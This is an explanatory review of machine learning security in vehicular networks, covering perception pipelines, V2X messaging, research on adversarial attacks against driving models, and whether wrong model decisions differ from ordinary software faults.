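# Machine Learning Security in Vehicular Networks: How Wrong Decisions Differ from Software Faults

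## Connected vehicles, their messages and the decisions left to trained models

A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles and with roadside equipment. An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by computer for part or all of a trip. Engineers increasingly combine the two, and in both they leave some decisions to machine learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Machine learning security in vehicular networks is the study of how these models fail and how an attacker can make them fail.

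A trained model can give a bad result even when its code runs exactly as the programmers intended. A *wrong decision* is any output of a trained model, or any action based on it, that does not fit the actual situation on the road. Engineers have decades of practice with ordinary software faults, such as a misplaced comparison or an overflowing counter, and much of the debate in the field is about how far that practice applies to wrong decisions.

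A car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. A lorry waiting at the kerb on the right hides a cyclist who is about to ride across the car's path, 40 metres ahead. The car will get there in just under three seconds. Hard braking (7 m/s²) stops it within about 14 metres, but if the chain from sensor to brake takes 0.3 seconds, the car covers another 4 metres before it slows. The system therefore has to register the cyclist while the car is still 18 metres away, which gives it roughly 1.6 seconds to do so.

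### From the sensors to the brakes

The camera delivers images. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and closing speed from the echo. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and builds a cloud of points from the time each pulse takes to return. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, gives a range of about 30 metres for cameras and short-range radar, 80 to 160 metres for LiDAR and medium-range radar, and 250 metres for long-range radar. Sensors on current robotaxis reach much further. Longer range does not help at this junction, though, because a lorry blocks light and laser pulses completely and blocks most of the radar signal. The remaining input is the radio receiver, which picks up messages from other vehicles and from the roadside.

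Qayyum and colleagues split the work that follows into perception, prediction, planning and control.

The perception stage turns raw images, point clouds and echoes from the sensors into a list of objects, each with a category, position, size and speed. If a lorry hides a cyclist, the list includes the lorry but not the cyclist until the cyclist's front wheel comes into view. Engineers nearly always use trained networks for this stage because nobody has managed to write rules that tell a cyclist from a signpost in every light and from every angle. Hand-written code around the networks aligns the sensors' clocks, merges detections of the same object and tracks each object from one frame to the next.

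Prediction uses that list, along with the objects' recent movements and a map. It produces one or more likely paths for each object over the next few seconds, often with a probability for each path. Older systems assumed that each object would continue in a straight line at its present speed. Newer ones mostly use trained models, because a cyclist who has stopped pedalling at a kerb may do several things, and a straight line covers only one of them.

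The planning stage combines the predictions with the route and the traffic rules to produce a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the car itself. A common design generates many candidate trajectories and scores each for collision risk, discomfort and delay. Engineers write some of the scoring terms by hand and leave others to a trained model. A planner may also slow the car simply because the lorry hides part of the junction. Engineers can write that rule by hand, and it needs no information about the cyclist.

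The control stage compares the planned trajectory with the car's measured speed and position many times a second and uses the difference to set brake pressure, steering angle and motor torque. Engineers usually write this stage by hand from the equations of motion. It follows whatever trajectory it receives, so if the plan includes a stop for a cyclist who does not exist, it will brake as precisely as it would for a real one.

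Some cars don't have these boundaries. Qayyum and colleagues describe a network by Bojarski and colleagues that computed steering directly from camera images and could drive on local roads and highways after training on a small amount of data. Tesla and several Chinese carmakers now advertise driver assistance with a similar design. Such a system may produce no object list for an engineer to inspect after a crash, which makes it harder to tell where the decision went wrong.

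### How a model arrives at "cyclist"

Much of perception relies on classifiers, which are functions that assign an input, such as a patch of a camera image, to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier's wrong decision is called a *misclassification*.

Inside, the classifier computes a raw score for each category. Suppose that the front wheel has just appeared and the scores are 2.0 for cyclist, 1.0 for pedestrian and 0.5 for background. The usual last step, softmax, turns the raw scores $z_k$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

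$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

That gives 0.63 for cyclist, 0.23 for pedestrian and 0.14 for background. The 0.63 is the confidence score. The formula does not guarantee that this score is an accurate probability, meaning that 63 out of 100 such patches contain a cyclist. Engineers have to check that separately, and they often find that the scores are too high.

The software then compares the score with a threshold, a fixed number that the score must reach before the rest of the software takes the object into account. A threshold of 0.5 puts the cyclist on the list, but a threshold of 0.7 leaves the cyclist off, although the classifier's best guess was right. A low threshold makes the vehicle brake for shadows and plastic bags, while a high one makes it miss people. No setting removes both errors as long as the scores for real cyclists and harmless patches overlap. The comparison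 is one line of ordinary code, and it can work perfectly at either threshold.

The raw scores depend on the model's parameters, often many millions of numbers, and training sets them. They start out more or less random. The training program feeds in an image that a person has labelled "cyclist" and measures the mismatch with a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the score for the correct category. For a score of 0.63 the loss is 0.46, and for 0.95 it would be 0.05. The program then works out, for every parameter, in which direction a small change would reduce the loss, and moves it slightly that way:

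$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. After millions of repetitions the loss is small on the training images, although no one has written a rule that a cyclist has two wheels.

Training adjusts the model's parameters using only the examples in the collection. Developers test the finished model on images they held back, but these normally come from the same collection, so a good result holds for inputs of the same kind, in about the same proportions. This approach assumes that training data and later inputs follow the same statistical distribution. Qayyum and colleagues call that assumption flawed for real-world use, since the two can differ and an attacker can exploit the difference. If the collection comes from dry, sunny streets, a good test result is little evidence that the model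 will recognise a cyclist in a rain cape at dusk. Softmax still produces scores that add up to one for such an image, and one of them may well be high.

### What the radio adds

Vehicle-to-everything, or V2X, is the general name for wireless communication between vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians and networks. Vehicle-to-vehicle links connect cars directly to each other, and vehicle-to-infrastructure links connect cars to roadside units, which are fixed radios on poles, gantries or traffic lights, sometimes with a camera or radar.

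*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) defines the three kinds of message that matter most. A status message reports the sender's position, speed and heading. Vehicles broadcast it up to ten times a second, as the Cooperative Awareness Message in Europe and the Basic Safety Message in North America. A hazard message, called the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message in Europe, reports an event such as an accident or emergency braking. A shared-object message, called the Collective Perception Message, lists things the sender's sensors have detected, such as nearby vehicles and pedestrians.

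At the junction, status messages don't help the car detect the cyclist. The lorry's message reports only the lorry, which the car's camera has already recorded, and an ordinary bicycle carries no transmitter. A shared-object message would help if it came from the lorry, provided the lorry has a sensor on its far side, or from a roadside unit with a view of the crossing. The car could then add the cyclist to its object list well before the front wheel appears. However, that entry would come from the sender's perception model and would include any mistake the model made. Digital signatures show that a message comes from an authorised sender and that nobody has altered it on the way, but they don't show that its content is true.

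The code that acts on messages can be quite simple. Gaber and colleagues built a traffic and radio simulation in which 150 of 1,870 vehicles adjust their speed based on the messages they receive. One application follows the reported motion of the vehicle ahead, another handles emergency-braking warnings, and a third uses reported movements and the road layout to find possible collisions at intersections. If several applications request a speed change at once, a fixed order applies: emergency braking, then the intersection warning, then car-following. In a tie, the lower speed is used. This is research software run in a simulator with message security switched off, but it shows that a hand-written rule can rely on data it cannot verify.

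Two families of radio carry the messages. IEEE 802.11p is a relative of Wi-Fi, known as DSRC in the United States and ITS-G5 in Europe. Cellular V2X (C-V2X) comes from the mobile-phone standards and has two modes, one through the mobile network and one directly between vehicles. Both families use frequencies around 5.9 GHz for the direct link in most regions. A radio of one family cannot decode the other's signal, so two cars with V2X radios may be unable to exchange messages directly.

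### Machine learning in the network itself

Trained models also run, or could run, in the communication system and in traffic management. Most of this is research.

The use most closely tied to safety is detecting false messages. A model receives a sequence of messages and classifies the reported movement as plausible or implausible. Researchers train and compare these models on labeled recordings from simulations. Gaber and colleagues trace these recordings back to VeReMi, a public dataset that initially covered five ways of falsifying a position. Its successor, VeReMi NextGen, has 15 attacks and a fixed split between training and test data.

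A model that controls traffic signals takes in counts from road detectors, or status messages from approaching cars, and chooses how long each direction gets a green light. Researchers usually train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that adjusts the model's parameters to increase a numerical reward, for instance one that rises as waiting time falls. The adaptive controllers that many cities have used for decades, such as SCOOT in Britain, do the same job with hand-written optimisation algorithms.

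Trained models could also manage radio capacity, which is limited because all vehicles in range share a narrow band. Qayyum and colleagues list research that uses reinforcement learning to allocate radio resources and neural networks or clustering to control congestion. In the direct mode of the first cellular V2X standard, by contrast, each radio follows a written procedure, monitoring the channel and then reserving slots that appear to be free.

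Traffic prediction is the furthest along in practical use. Navigation services already forecast travel times with trained models, and researchers have tried Markov models and other methods to predict where individual vehicles will be, so that the network can route data to them. The stakes differ a lot between these tasks. A poor traffic forecast leaves a driver in a queue for some minutes, whereas a false message that passes the detector may trigger a braking command.

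### What was on the road in late 2026

Driverless taxis are a commercial service, but they operate only within a set area and under set conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles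 of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

Waymo also reports nine crashes with cyclists in which someone was injured, compared with the 65 it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The company made this comparison itself, using a benchmark from police records that it adjusts for unreported crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, so it does not measure the number of wrong decisions.

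V2X is much less common. Traffic Technology Today reported that Juan Alamo, a Toyota engineer, spoke of 2.5 million equipped vehicles on European roads and around 3,000 roadside units. The European Union has some 250 million cars, so about one in a hundred is equipped, and the chance that two vehicles meeting at random both have a radio is about one in ten thousand. The systems on sale mostly warn a person. Volkswagen's Car2X, for example, alerts the driver to a broken-down vehicle behind a blind curve (Neacsu, *Car2X vehicle-to-everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*). The EU has no common regulation for such services. The European Commission's 2019 rules never entered into force because Parliament and Council objected, and work on new ones has only begun (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026).

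China has chosen the cellular family. 范 (2026), in the National Business Daily article *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, reports that the country had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, and that 344,000 passenger cars, or 4.03% of the market, were delivered with factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of the year. A draft national standard would make direct C-V2X radios compulsory in new commercial coaches and lorries 25 months after it takes effect. The 2027 edition of the Chinese crash-rating programme includes a V2X test in which a crossing vehicle is hidden from view. This is close to the scene with the lorry, except that the hidden vehicle can carry a transmitter.

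India has published a draft rule that would require C-V2X radios for vehicle-to-vehicle communication in new vehicles, including two-wheelers, from October 2028, according to *Auto firms comfortable with V2V rollout after longer implementation window* (Patel, 2026). In the United States, the regulator adopted rules in November 2024 that move the 5.9 GHz band towards C-V2X. Federally funded sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah had completed two of three readiness demonstrations, according to *V2X Market worth $4.05 billion by 2035* (2026), a press release from the market-research firm MarketsandMarkets that cites the Department of Transportation.

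Cars that brake automatically for a cyclist they know about only from a radio message therefore still exist mostly in trials and simulations. 范 quotes a timetable from Li Keqiang, chief scientist of China's national centre for connected vehicles, under which roadside data should reach production cars through dashboard apps and displays in 2026 and be linked to the automated driving system in 2027.

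## How researchers have described the danger

In their 2019 survey, Qayyum and colleagues write that a wrong machine learning decision in a vehicular network "may not only be a nuisance but can lead to loss of precious lives". They never set out the argument for this in steps, but it rests on five premises:

1. Trained models decide at points where safety depends on the result.
2. Developers build these models for benign, stationary conditions, in which nobody interferes and later inputs resemble the training data.
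3. An attacker can make the models err.
4. Wireless connections give the attacker more ways in.
5. An error can kill.

The conclusion is only that such deaths can happen. Qayyum and colleagues don't estimate how often they happen, and their evidence for the five premises is uneven.

### What the 2019 survey supports and what it assumes

Plenty of evidence shows that models make safety-critical decisions. The paper cites research systems that find obstacles, track pedestrians, predict trajectories and steer. Most were prototypes, so they are weak evidence of what carmakers were selling in 2019. Driverless taxis have since removed most of the doubt, because they depend on trained perception models throughout every trip.

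Experiments also support the point about benign conditions. In some of them, researchers fooled image classifiers just by rotating or shifting the picture. Tian and colleagues built a tool called DeepTest, which changes the weather and lighting in driving scenes and feeds the results to a network. It found mistakes in three networks that had taken top places in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. DeepTest ran the networks on generated images rather than in cars, so Qayyum and colleagues overstate the result when they write that these mistakes "led to fatal accidents".

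The authors focus mostly on attacks. They tabulate ten works in which researchers showed altered traffic signs, billboards or vehicle paint to trained networks, or disturbed a simulated vehicle. The result is usually a wrong output, such as a missed sign or a changed steering angle. Only one of the ten, by Boloor and colleagues, resulted in a crash, which occurred in the driving simulator CARLA. The ten works are good evidence that attackers can cause errors, but much weaker evidence that they can cause collisions.

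On connectivity, the survey draws on network security and describes Sybil attacks, in which one vehicle pretends to be many, and replay attacks, in which an attacker rebroadcasts old messages. It also cites a study by Garip and colleagues showing that a group of compromised vehicles could cause severe congestion on busy stretches of road. These attacks work through messages and protocols, and none of the ten attacks on driving models in the survey's table reaches its target by radio. An attacker may well be able to mislead a trained model through V2X, but the 2019 survey assumes this more than it shows it.

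As evidence that errors can kill, the authors list six crashes between 2014 and 2018, two of them fatal. In 2016 a Tesla driver died after the car failed to tell a white lorry from a bright sky, and in 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Any source the authors give for a crash is a shortened web link rather than an investigation report. They attribute the crashes to "unintended adversarial conditions" and say that the networks had created adversarial examples by accident. This conflicts with their own definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has altered to make the model err, since nobody deliberately made the lorry hard to distinguish from the sky.

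The deaths therefore show that errors can kill, and the experiments show that attackers can cause errors. The survey includes no case in which an attacker deceived a model on a public road and someone was hurt. Qayyum and colleagues infer that this could happen. The inference is reasonable, since a car that fails to detect a lorry responds the same way whether or not an attacker caused the error, but it skips a step. A wrong output has to get through tracking, planning and any backup system before it affects the car's movement. The survey mentions this only in passing, in its review of test methods, where it cites Dreossi and colleagues as saying that not every adversarial observation leads to a harmful action. If so, an attack that fools a classifier nine times in ten may cause far fewer crashes than that rate suggests.

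A programming error in brake software can kill people, as can a wrong decision by a machine learning model, so the possibility of death doesn't show that wrong decisions are a special kind of problem.

Parts of the survey are dated. Its attack figures come from networks of about 2018: one method fooled a sign classifier in 99.7% of attempts, and another hid signs from object detectors in about 86% of video frames. In nine of the ten works, the attacker had full knowledge of the model in at least some of the tests. The figures also call for caution, since the survey gives the effect of one hostile billboard on the steering angle as 26.44 degrees in the text and 23 degrees in a table. The forecasts have aged worse. The survey predicted driverless public transport by 2025 and, by 2030, vehicles at level 5, the top of the industry's automation scale, which can drive without human help in all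 conditions. Public transport generally still has drivers, and robotaxis in 2026 operate only in set areas.

### Two literatures that rarely met

The survey's lasting contribution is probably that it brought together research on vehicles and research on attacks on machine learning. Qayyum and colleagues compare their paper with eight earlier surveys. Three are about vehicles and don't cover such attacks. The other five are about the attacks, and none covers connected vehicles, though one, on computer vision, deals partly with autonomous vehicles.

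The oldest of the eight is a 2014 survey by Mejri, Ben-Othman and Hamdi of security problems in vehicular networks and possible cryptographic solutions. Work in this tradition uses digital signatures and adds a timestamp or a one-time random number to expose replayed messages. This approach works best against outsiders and helps little when a perception model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, because every message and signature can still be valid.

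Early research on attacking machine learning had little to do with vehicles. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues showed how spammers could evade a trained filter, and later work dealt with malware hidden in PDF files. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. The standard formulation that emerged looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model output a category the attacker has chosen. It applies to a photograph of a cat as well as to one of a stop sign, which is why the methods spread so quickly. But it considers only the model's output and leaves out speed, braking distance and conflicting readings from a second sensor.

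Qayyum and colleagues drew up the comparison table to show what was new about their own survey, the only one with a tick in every column. The table compares surveys and leaves out experiments. Researchers had been attacking traffic-sign classifiers for some time before 2019, so experiments combined the two fields before surveys did.

### Models that guard and models that need guarding

Suppose a car with valid credentials broadcasts a false position that puts it in the next lane. Some researchers try to make the trained detector on a nearby vehicle catch more such messages. Others study whether an attacker who knows about the detector could send a series of false positions that it would accept. People call the first machine learning for security and the second the security of machine learning. The names are easy to mix up, and one model can be the subject of both.

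*Machine Learning for Security in Vehicular Networks* (Talpur and Gurusamy, 2021) surveys trained models as a means of protection, because authentication does not detect false content. These models detect attacks and intrusions, estimate how far to trust a sender, protect privacy or recognise a driver. Talpur and Gurusamy list 22 earlier surveys and judge that six contain no machine learning. Their comparison has a column for the kind of learning each survey covers but none for attacks on the learned models.

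Boualouache and Engel (2022), in *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond*, focus on misbehaviour detection, the field's name for plausibility checks on authenticated messages. Certificates can't stop insider attackers, who already hold valid ones, so networks also need a detector to find these attackers and exclude them. Boualouache and Engel counted the trained detectors published each year from 2011 to 2021 and found a marked rise in the later years, which they attribute to the research community's trust in machine learning.

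This work addressed a threat that the methods in the older cryptographic surveys could do little about, but it also added another trained model to the system, and that model can make wrong decisions. It may let false messages through, or it may reject a true one and discard a real warning. If the system automatically excludes the senders of rejected messages, an honest vehicle may lose access to the network. A detector that scores well on recorded attacks has been tested only against attackers who didn't adapt to it, yet Boualouache and Engel describe attackers as increasingly intelligent and strategic.

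Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021), in *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, combine the two lines of research. In cyber-physical systems, computers monitor and control physical equipment, often over a network. Their examples include vehicles, factories, medical devices and power grids. They argue that if engineers use trained models to secure such a system, the models themselves must be resilient, meaning able to withstand disruption and keep working during an attack. They aim for resilience because they think preventing every attack is becoming unrealistic. They add that attackers can use defensive methods for their own purposes.

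Resilience is a useful idea here because it draws attention to what happens after a model fails. It is harder to apply to a car than to a server, which only has to keep answering requests. A car that can no longer rely on its camera may do better to stop, unless it is somewhere dangerous, such as a level crossing. Olowononi and colleagues also write that failures in cyber-physical systems do more serious damage to life and infrastructure than failures in ordinary information technology. They give this in their introduction as a reason for the research, without presenting a comparison of the two there. The claim covers the whole system, so it applies to hardware faults such as a broken cable as well as to failures of a trained model.

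In February 2021 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a joint report, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*. Its examples are familiar from the research, such as paint on the road that misleads navigation and stickers that hide a stop sign. It recommends organisational measures, including regular security assessments of models and data throughout their life and security policies that extend to suppliers. These measures involve people whom the technical surveys tend to leave out, such as a supplier who trains a model and a manufacturer who has to respond when it fails. The report is advice rather than law, and it can't establish how likely a given attack is to hurt anyone.

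### From labels to the behaviour of the vehicle

For years researchers measured the danger mainly by altering a set of images and counting how many the model still got right. More recent reviews also cover what the machine does next. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviews 237 papers selected from 1,041 search results. Of these, 158 deal with computer vision in general and 79 with autonomous systems, including drones and robots as well as cars. Only 15 of the 79 appeared before 2020. The counts are rough because the review sorted papers partly by keyword and applied looser criteria to studies of real-world systems, but the growth in research on autonomous systems is clear.

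Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point to simulators in which the vehicle reacts to what it senses as a better test than common image collections such as ImageNet and CIFAR. Their reason is that a driving system passes the output of one model to the next with little human checking. If the perception stage misses a cyclist, the planner works out a path as though the road were clear. The car then moves, which changes what the camera sees. Image collections can't reproduce this, because a single picture has no next frame and no second sensor. The researchers cite evidence that robustness scores on such collections often overstate safety in the real world. They also cite cases where results from simulation failed to carry over to reality.

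Research practice has changed less than the reviews might suggest. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues find that researchers still test most defences, even those designed for autonomous systems, at the perception stage and don't systematically follow the effects into planning and control. Results are also hard to compare because teams use different sensors and scenarios, and a small change in simulator settings or attack placement can produce a very different result for the same defence.

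The three researchers write that weaknesses in vision models cannot be isolated locally because the stages are so tightly coupled. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports. They say that combining several sensors can amplify an error, but they also describe a defence that uses several sensors to compensate when an attacker blinds one of them. They acknowledge a dispute over how well physical attacks work. Whether an error grows or disappears before it reaches the brakes depends on the vehicle's design, so it has to be measured for each design.

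Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that if the software merges camera and LiDAR data before checking either, a disturbance in one can spread into the shared picture of the road. If the software first makes a separate decision from each sensor's data, it can compare the results more easily, but it loses some of the benefit of joint reasoning. Equipment also varies widely between vehicles. Gupta and Passerone list eight to eleven exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla, and 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system. An attack that works on one of these may fail on the other, so readers need to know which vehicle was tested to interpret a success rate.

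Gupta and Passerone trace attacks from the sensors to the motion estimates that planning relies on. They cover vehicle control and V2X only where these affect vision or depend on it. They took 16 known points of attack on biometric systems, such as fingerprint scanners, matched them to the parts of a vehicle's vision system, and grouped the results under data, models and inputs. This lets them compare attacks by the access each one requires. An attacker only has to put a printed patch where the camera can see it, while poisoning, which means corrupting the training data or process, generally requires privileged access to the developer's systems.

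Gupta and Passerone then rate each attack by its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign counts as a breach of integrity, and so does one that makes it misread a parking sign, although the likely consequences are very different. Snow covering the stop sign may also lead the car to drive through the junction, but because nobody put the snow there to deceive the car, they class it as an environmental factor that can strengthen or mask an attack.

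## What separates a wrong decision from a software fault

A car that drives past a snow-covered stop sign has gone wrong, but its manufacturer may insist that nothing in it was faulty. Whether that is true depends on what "fault" means. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the best-known version of the vocabulary used in dependable computing. A *fault* is the cause of a problem, an *error* is the incorrect internal state it produces, and a *failure* is the event in which the system stops delivering correct service.

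### A wrong unit in a brake controller

Suppose a brake controller calculates the last moment at which a car must start braking for an obstacle. It receives the speed in miles per hour, but the programmer assumed kilometres per hour, so the code divides by 3.6 to get metres per second. At 50 km/h, the controller receives 31 and calculates a speed of 8.6 m/s, when the true speed is 13.9 m/s. With hard braking (7 m/s²) and a delay of 0.3 seconds, it allows about 8 metres for a stop that takes 18. The car hits the obstacle at roughly 43 km/h.

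The fault is the wrong conversion, which was in the code from the start but stayed dormant until a speed reading activated it. The error is the 8.6 in the controller's memory, and the failure is the late braking. Many errors never cause a failure. If the road is clear, the program overwrites the 8.6 with the next value. When the controller does fail, its failure is a fault within the larger system, the car, whose own failure is the collision.

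This bug triggers no check or warning light because 8.6 m/s is a plausible speed. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignalled failure. It shows that ordinary software, like a trained model, can be wrong without warning.

They also measure failure against what a system is for, not only against its specification. A service fails if it departs from its specification or if the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". By this definition, a perception system that misses a cyclist has failed, whatever its specification says. The dispute is over whether a fault, in any useful sense of the word, caused the failure.

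### No specification for "pedestrian"

The argument that wrong decisions differ from software faults starts with how engineers find the wrong conversion. Somebody can state what the code should do for every possible input (multiply miles per hour by 0.447), and a reviewer can compare the program with that statement and point to the line that departs from it. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, relies on this kind of comparison. Engineers refine each requirement into more detailed ones until they reach the code, and verify each step against the one before.

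Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask how to specify pedestrian recognition. They take up a point by Spanfelner and colleagues that some perception tasks may be impossible to specify. "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is psychological evidence that rules capture such categories only partly and that people also need examples. A computer would need a rule about pixels. A grey image patch of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about $10^{9864}$ forms, and nobody knows how to write a rule that sorts all of them into pedestrians and everything else.

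The training set takes the place of the specification, and it is always incomplete. If the model misses a pedestrian, an engineer who steps through the program will see it multiply and add the right numbers in the right order. The model's answer comes from many parameters together, and usually none of them is wrong by itself.

The argument is good, but parts of it claim too much. Plenty of ordinary bugs have no single faulty line either. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) found that repairing a wrongly implemented algorithm in driving software changed 104 lines on average. Ordinary faults can also be hard to reproduce. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most development faults that remain in large systems show up only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A wrong answer from a network with fixed parameters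 is easier to reproduce, because the same image will normally produce it again, though the engineer may still be unable to explain it.

"Pedestrian" also has a partial specification. Salay and colleagues point out that "identify pedestrians" works well as a high-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can specify what data to collect and state partial properties, such as a pedestrian's maximum height. They lack the part of the specification that connects the requirement to the camera's pixels.

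Developers commonly fill that gap with a percentage. If the requirement is to detect 99.9% of the pedestrians in 10,000 test images that each show one, a model that misses ten passes. One wrong result from the speed conversion proves that the brake controller has a fault, but one missed pedestrian doesn't prove that the model has violated its specification. This contrast seems to be the most solid part of the argument. Salay and colleagues similarly write that designers must assume a trained component will fail periodically. They add that even a correct estimate of the error rate may not match the rate a vehicle experiences on the road, because the vehicle will encounter only a finite number of inputs.

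### People choose the data

One can object that a model's behaviour has human causes, like any other program's. People can make mistakes when they collect the training images, label them or set the thresholds. Avižienis and colleagues' class of development faults covers such mistakes, including deliberate choices that turn out to be wrong. For example, an engineer might raise the detection threshold to stop a car braking for plastic bags, and the car might then ignore a cyclist. Developers often recognise such a fault only after the system has misbehaved.

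Salay and colleagues partly agree. They accept that trained models have faults of their own, in the training set, the network's layout or the learning algorithm. But they find that any such fault results in an incorrect output for some input, which is how most software fails, so they conclude that the existing methods of failure analysis apply.

Some researchers already count model problems as bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study in which Tang and colleagues sorted 235 bugs in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, into five categories. One category was for faults in the neural network. The largest, with 31.48% of the bugs, was for problems with the interfaces to different makes of car.

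The objection counters the view that wrong decisions just happen and nobody is responsible for them, but it is less helpful for finding the cause. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to judge what the cause was. For the brake controller, developers can test that judgement by correcting the conversion and running the program again. The error disappears, and the unrelated functions stay as they were. Retraining a model with more pictures of cyclists in rain capes may fix one miss but also change other outputs. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different model even from the same data. A developer who blames every miss on a gap in the data after the event, without a test of this kind, is using "fault" to mean only a bad result.

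### Requirements that nobody wrote

Conventional programmers also work from incomplete specifications. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault and list unwarranted assumptions among the causes. For example, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly reported that the nose was too high. The software contained no trained model and did broadly what Boeing had designed it to do, so engineers would not have found the problem by looking for code that departed from its requirement.

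A program without any machine learning can also run as designed and still kill people, but the fix is different. Boeing's engineers could write down the missing requirements, which were to compare two sensors and limit how often the function may act. After a car misses a cyclist in a rain cape, its developers can add pictures of rain capes to the training data, but they still can't write a rule that ensures the car will recognize the next unusual cyclist.

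The difference between a wrong decision and a software fault depends more on the task than on the technique. A hand-written pedestrian detector would also lack a complete specification, while an engineer could check a network trained to convert miles per hour into metres per second against the formula across the whole range of speeds. Salay and colleagues similarly recommend that a standard treat functions differently depending on whether engineers can specify them fully. It can require conventional programming for those they can, but for perception it should allow trained models and relax the demand for a complete specification.

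### Ordinary faults kill, and automated cars have them

Severity doesn't separate wrong decisions from software faults. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. One of its bugs was a one-byte counter that rolled over to zero at every 256th step, which made the program skip a safety check. In printing software, the same bug might only ruin a print job. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by their consequences, but they classify faults by other criteria, such as when the fault arose and whether anyone meant harm.

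Automated vehicles have many ordinary bugs. Garcia and colleagues studied Apollo, developed by the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, run by an industry foundation. Both are open-source systems meant to drive without human help in certain areas. The researchers searched the projects' accepted code changes up to mid-2019 for words such as "fix" and "bug". Two of them examined each of these changes separately, then settled their differences.

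Garcia and colleagues counted 499 bugs. Wrongly implemented algorithms caused 139. Incorrect configurations caused 136, many of which only stopped the software from compiling. In 140 cases, or 28%, the bug directly affected how the vehicle drove, most often its speed, trajectory or position in the lane. The planning software had 135 bugs and the perception software had 83. Only five reports explicitly mentioned safety or security, but the researchers think many of the driving bugs were probably safety-critical.

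The count includes some duplicates. Without them, Autoware has 211 bugs instead of 256, and the total would be 454. The study also can't show whether ordinary bugs outnumber wrong decisions. Its 13 root causes don't include bad training data or wrong labels, and its "Data" category covers wrongly defined data structures. Researchers who look for bugs in code changes will mostly find bugs that somebody fixed by changing code, so they may never count a detector that misses one cyclist in a thousand. Garcia and colleagues mention the fatal Uber crash of 2018 as a reason to study bugs, but they don't trace the crash to a bug.

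A larger follow-up, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation. They examined 1,331 fixes in the same two projects up to November 2023. Changes to path planning made up 22.9% of the repair patterns, and changes to how sensor data is interpreted made up only 2.3%. They included only single-file repairs, which probably leaves out some of the more complicated ones.

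### Four hard cases

Suppose an annotator labels a picture of a cyclist as "background". This is close to an ordinary bug, because annotators work from written instructions and the label departs from them. During training, if the model gives "background" a score of 0.14, the wrong label produces a loss of about 2, and the training program shifts the parameters away from the right answer. One such image among a million will probably make no noticeable difference, but if the annotators mislabel every cyclist towing a trailer, the model may well learn to ignore such cyclists. Anyone who opens the file can see the wrong labels, but it is hard to prove that they caused the model to miss a particular cyclist on the road. Salay and colleagues mention a debugging technique by Chakarov and colleagues that traces misclassifications back to bad training data.

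Even if all the labels are correct, the car may meet something that was never in the training data, such as a kangaroo. Avižienis and colleagues count an omission as a fault if somebody should have acted and didn't, so whether this omission is a fault depends on whether the developers should have included kangaroos. Most people would say they should have if the car is sold in Australia, but hardly anyone would if it is sold only in Finland. If the written data requirements include kangaroos and the collection has none, the developers have departed from a specification in the usual way, whereas if nobody thought of kangaroos, the requirements themselves were incomplete. But no list can include everything that might turn up on a road, and the missing-specification argument is strongest at the point where it stops making sense to call each missing item a fault.

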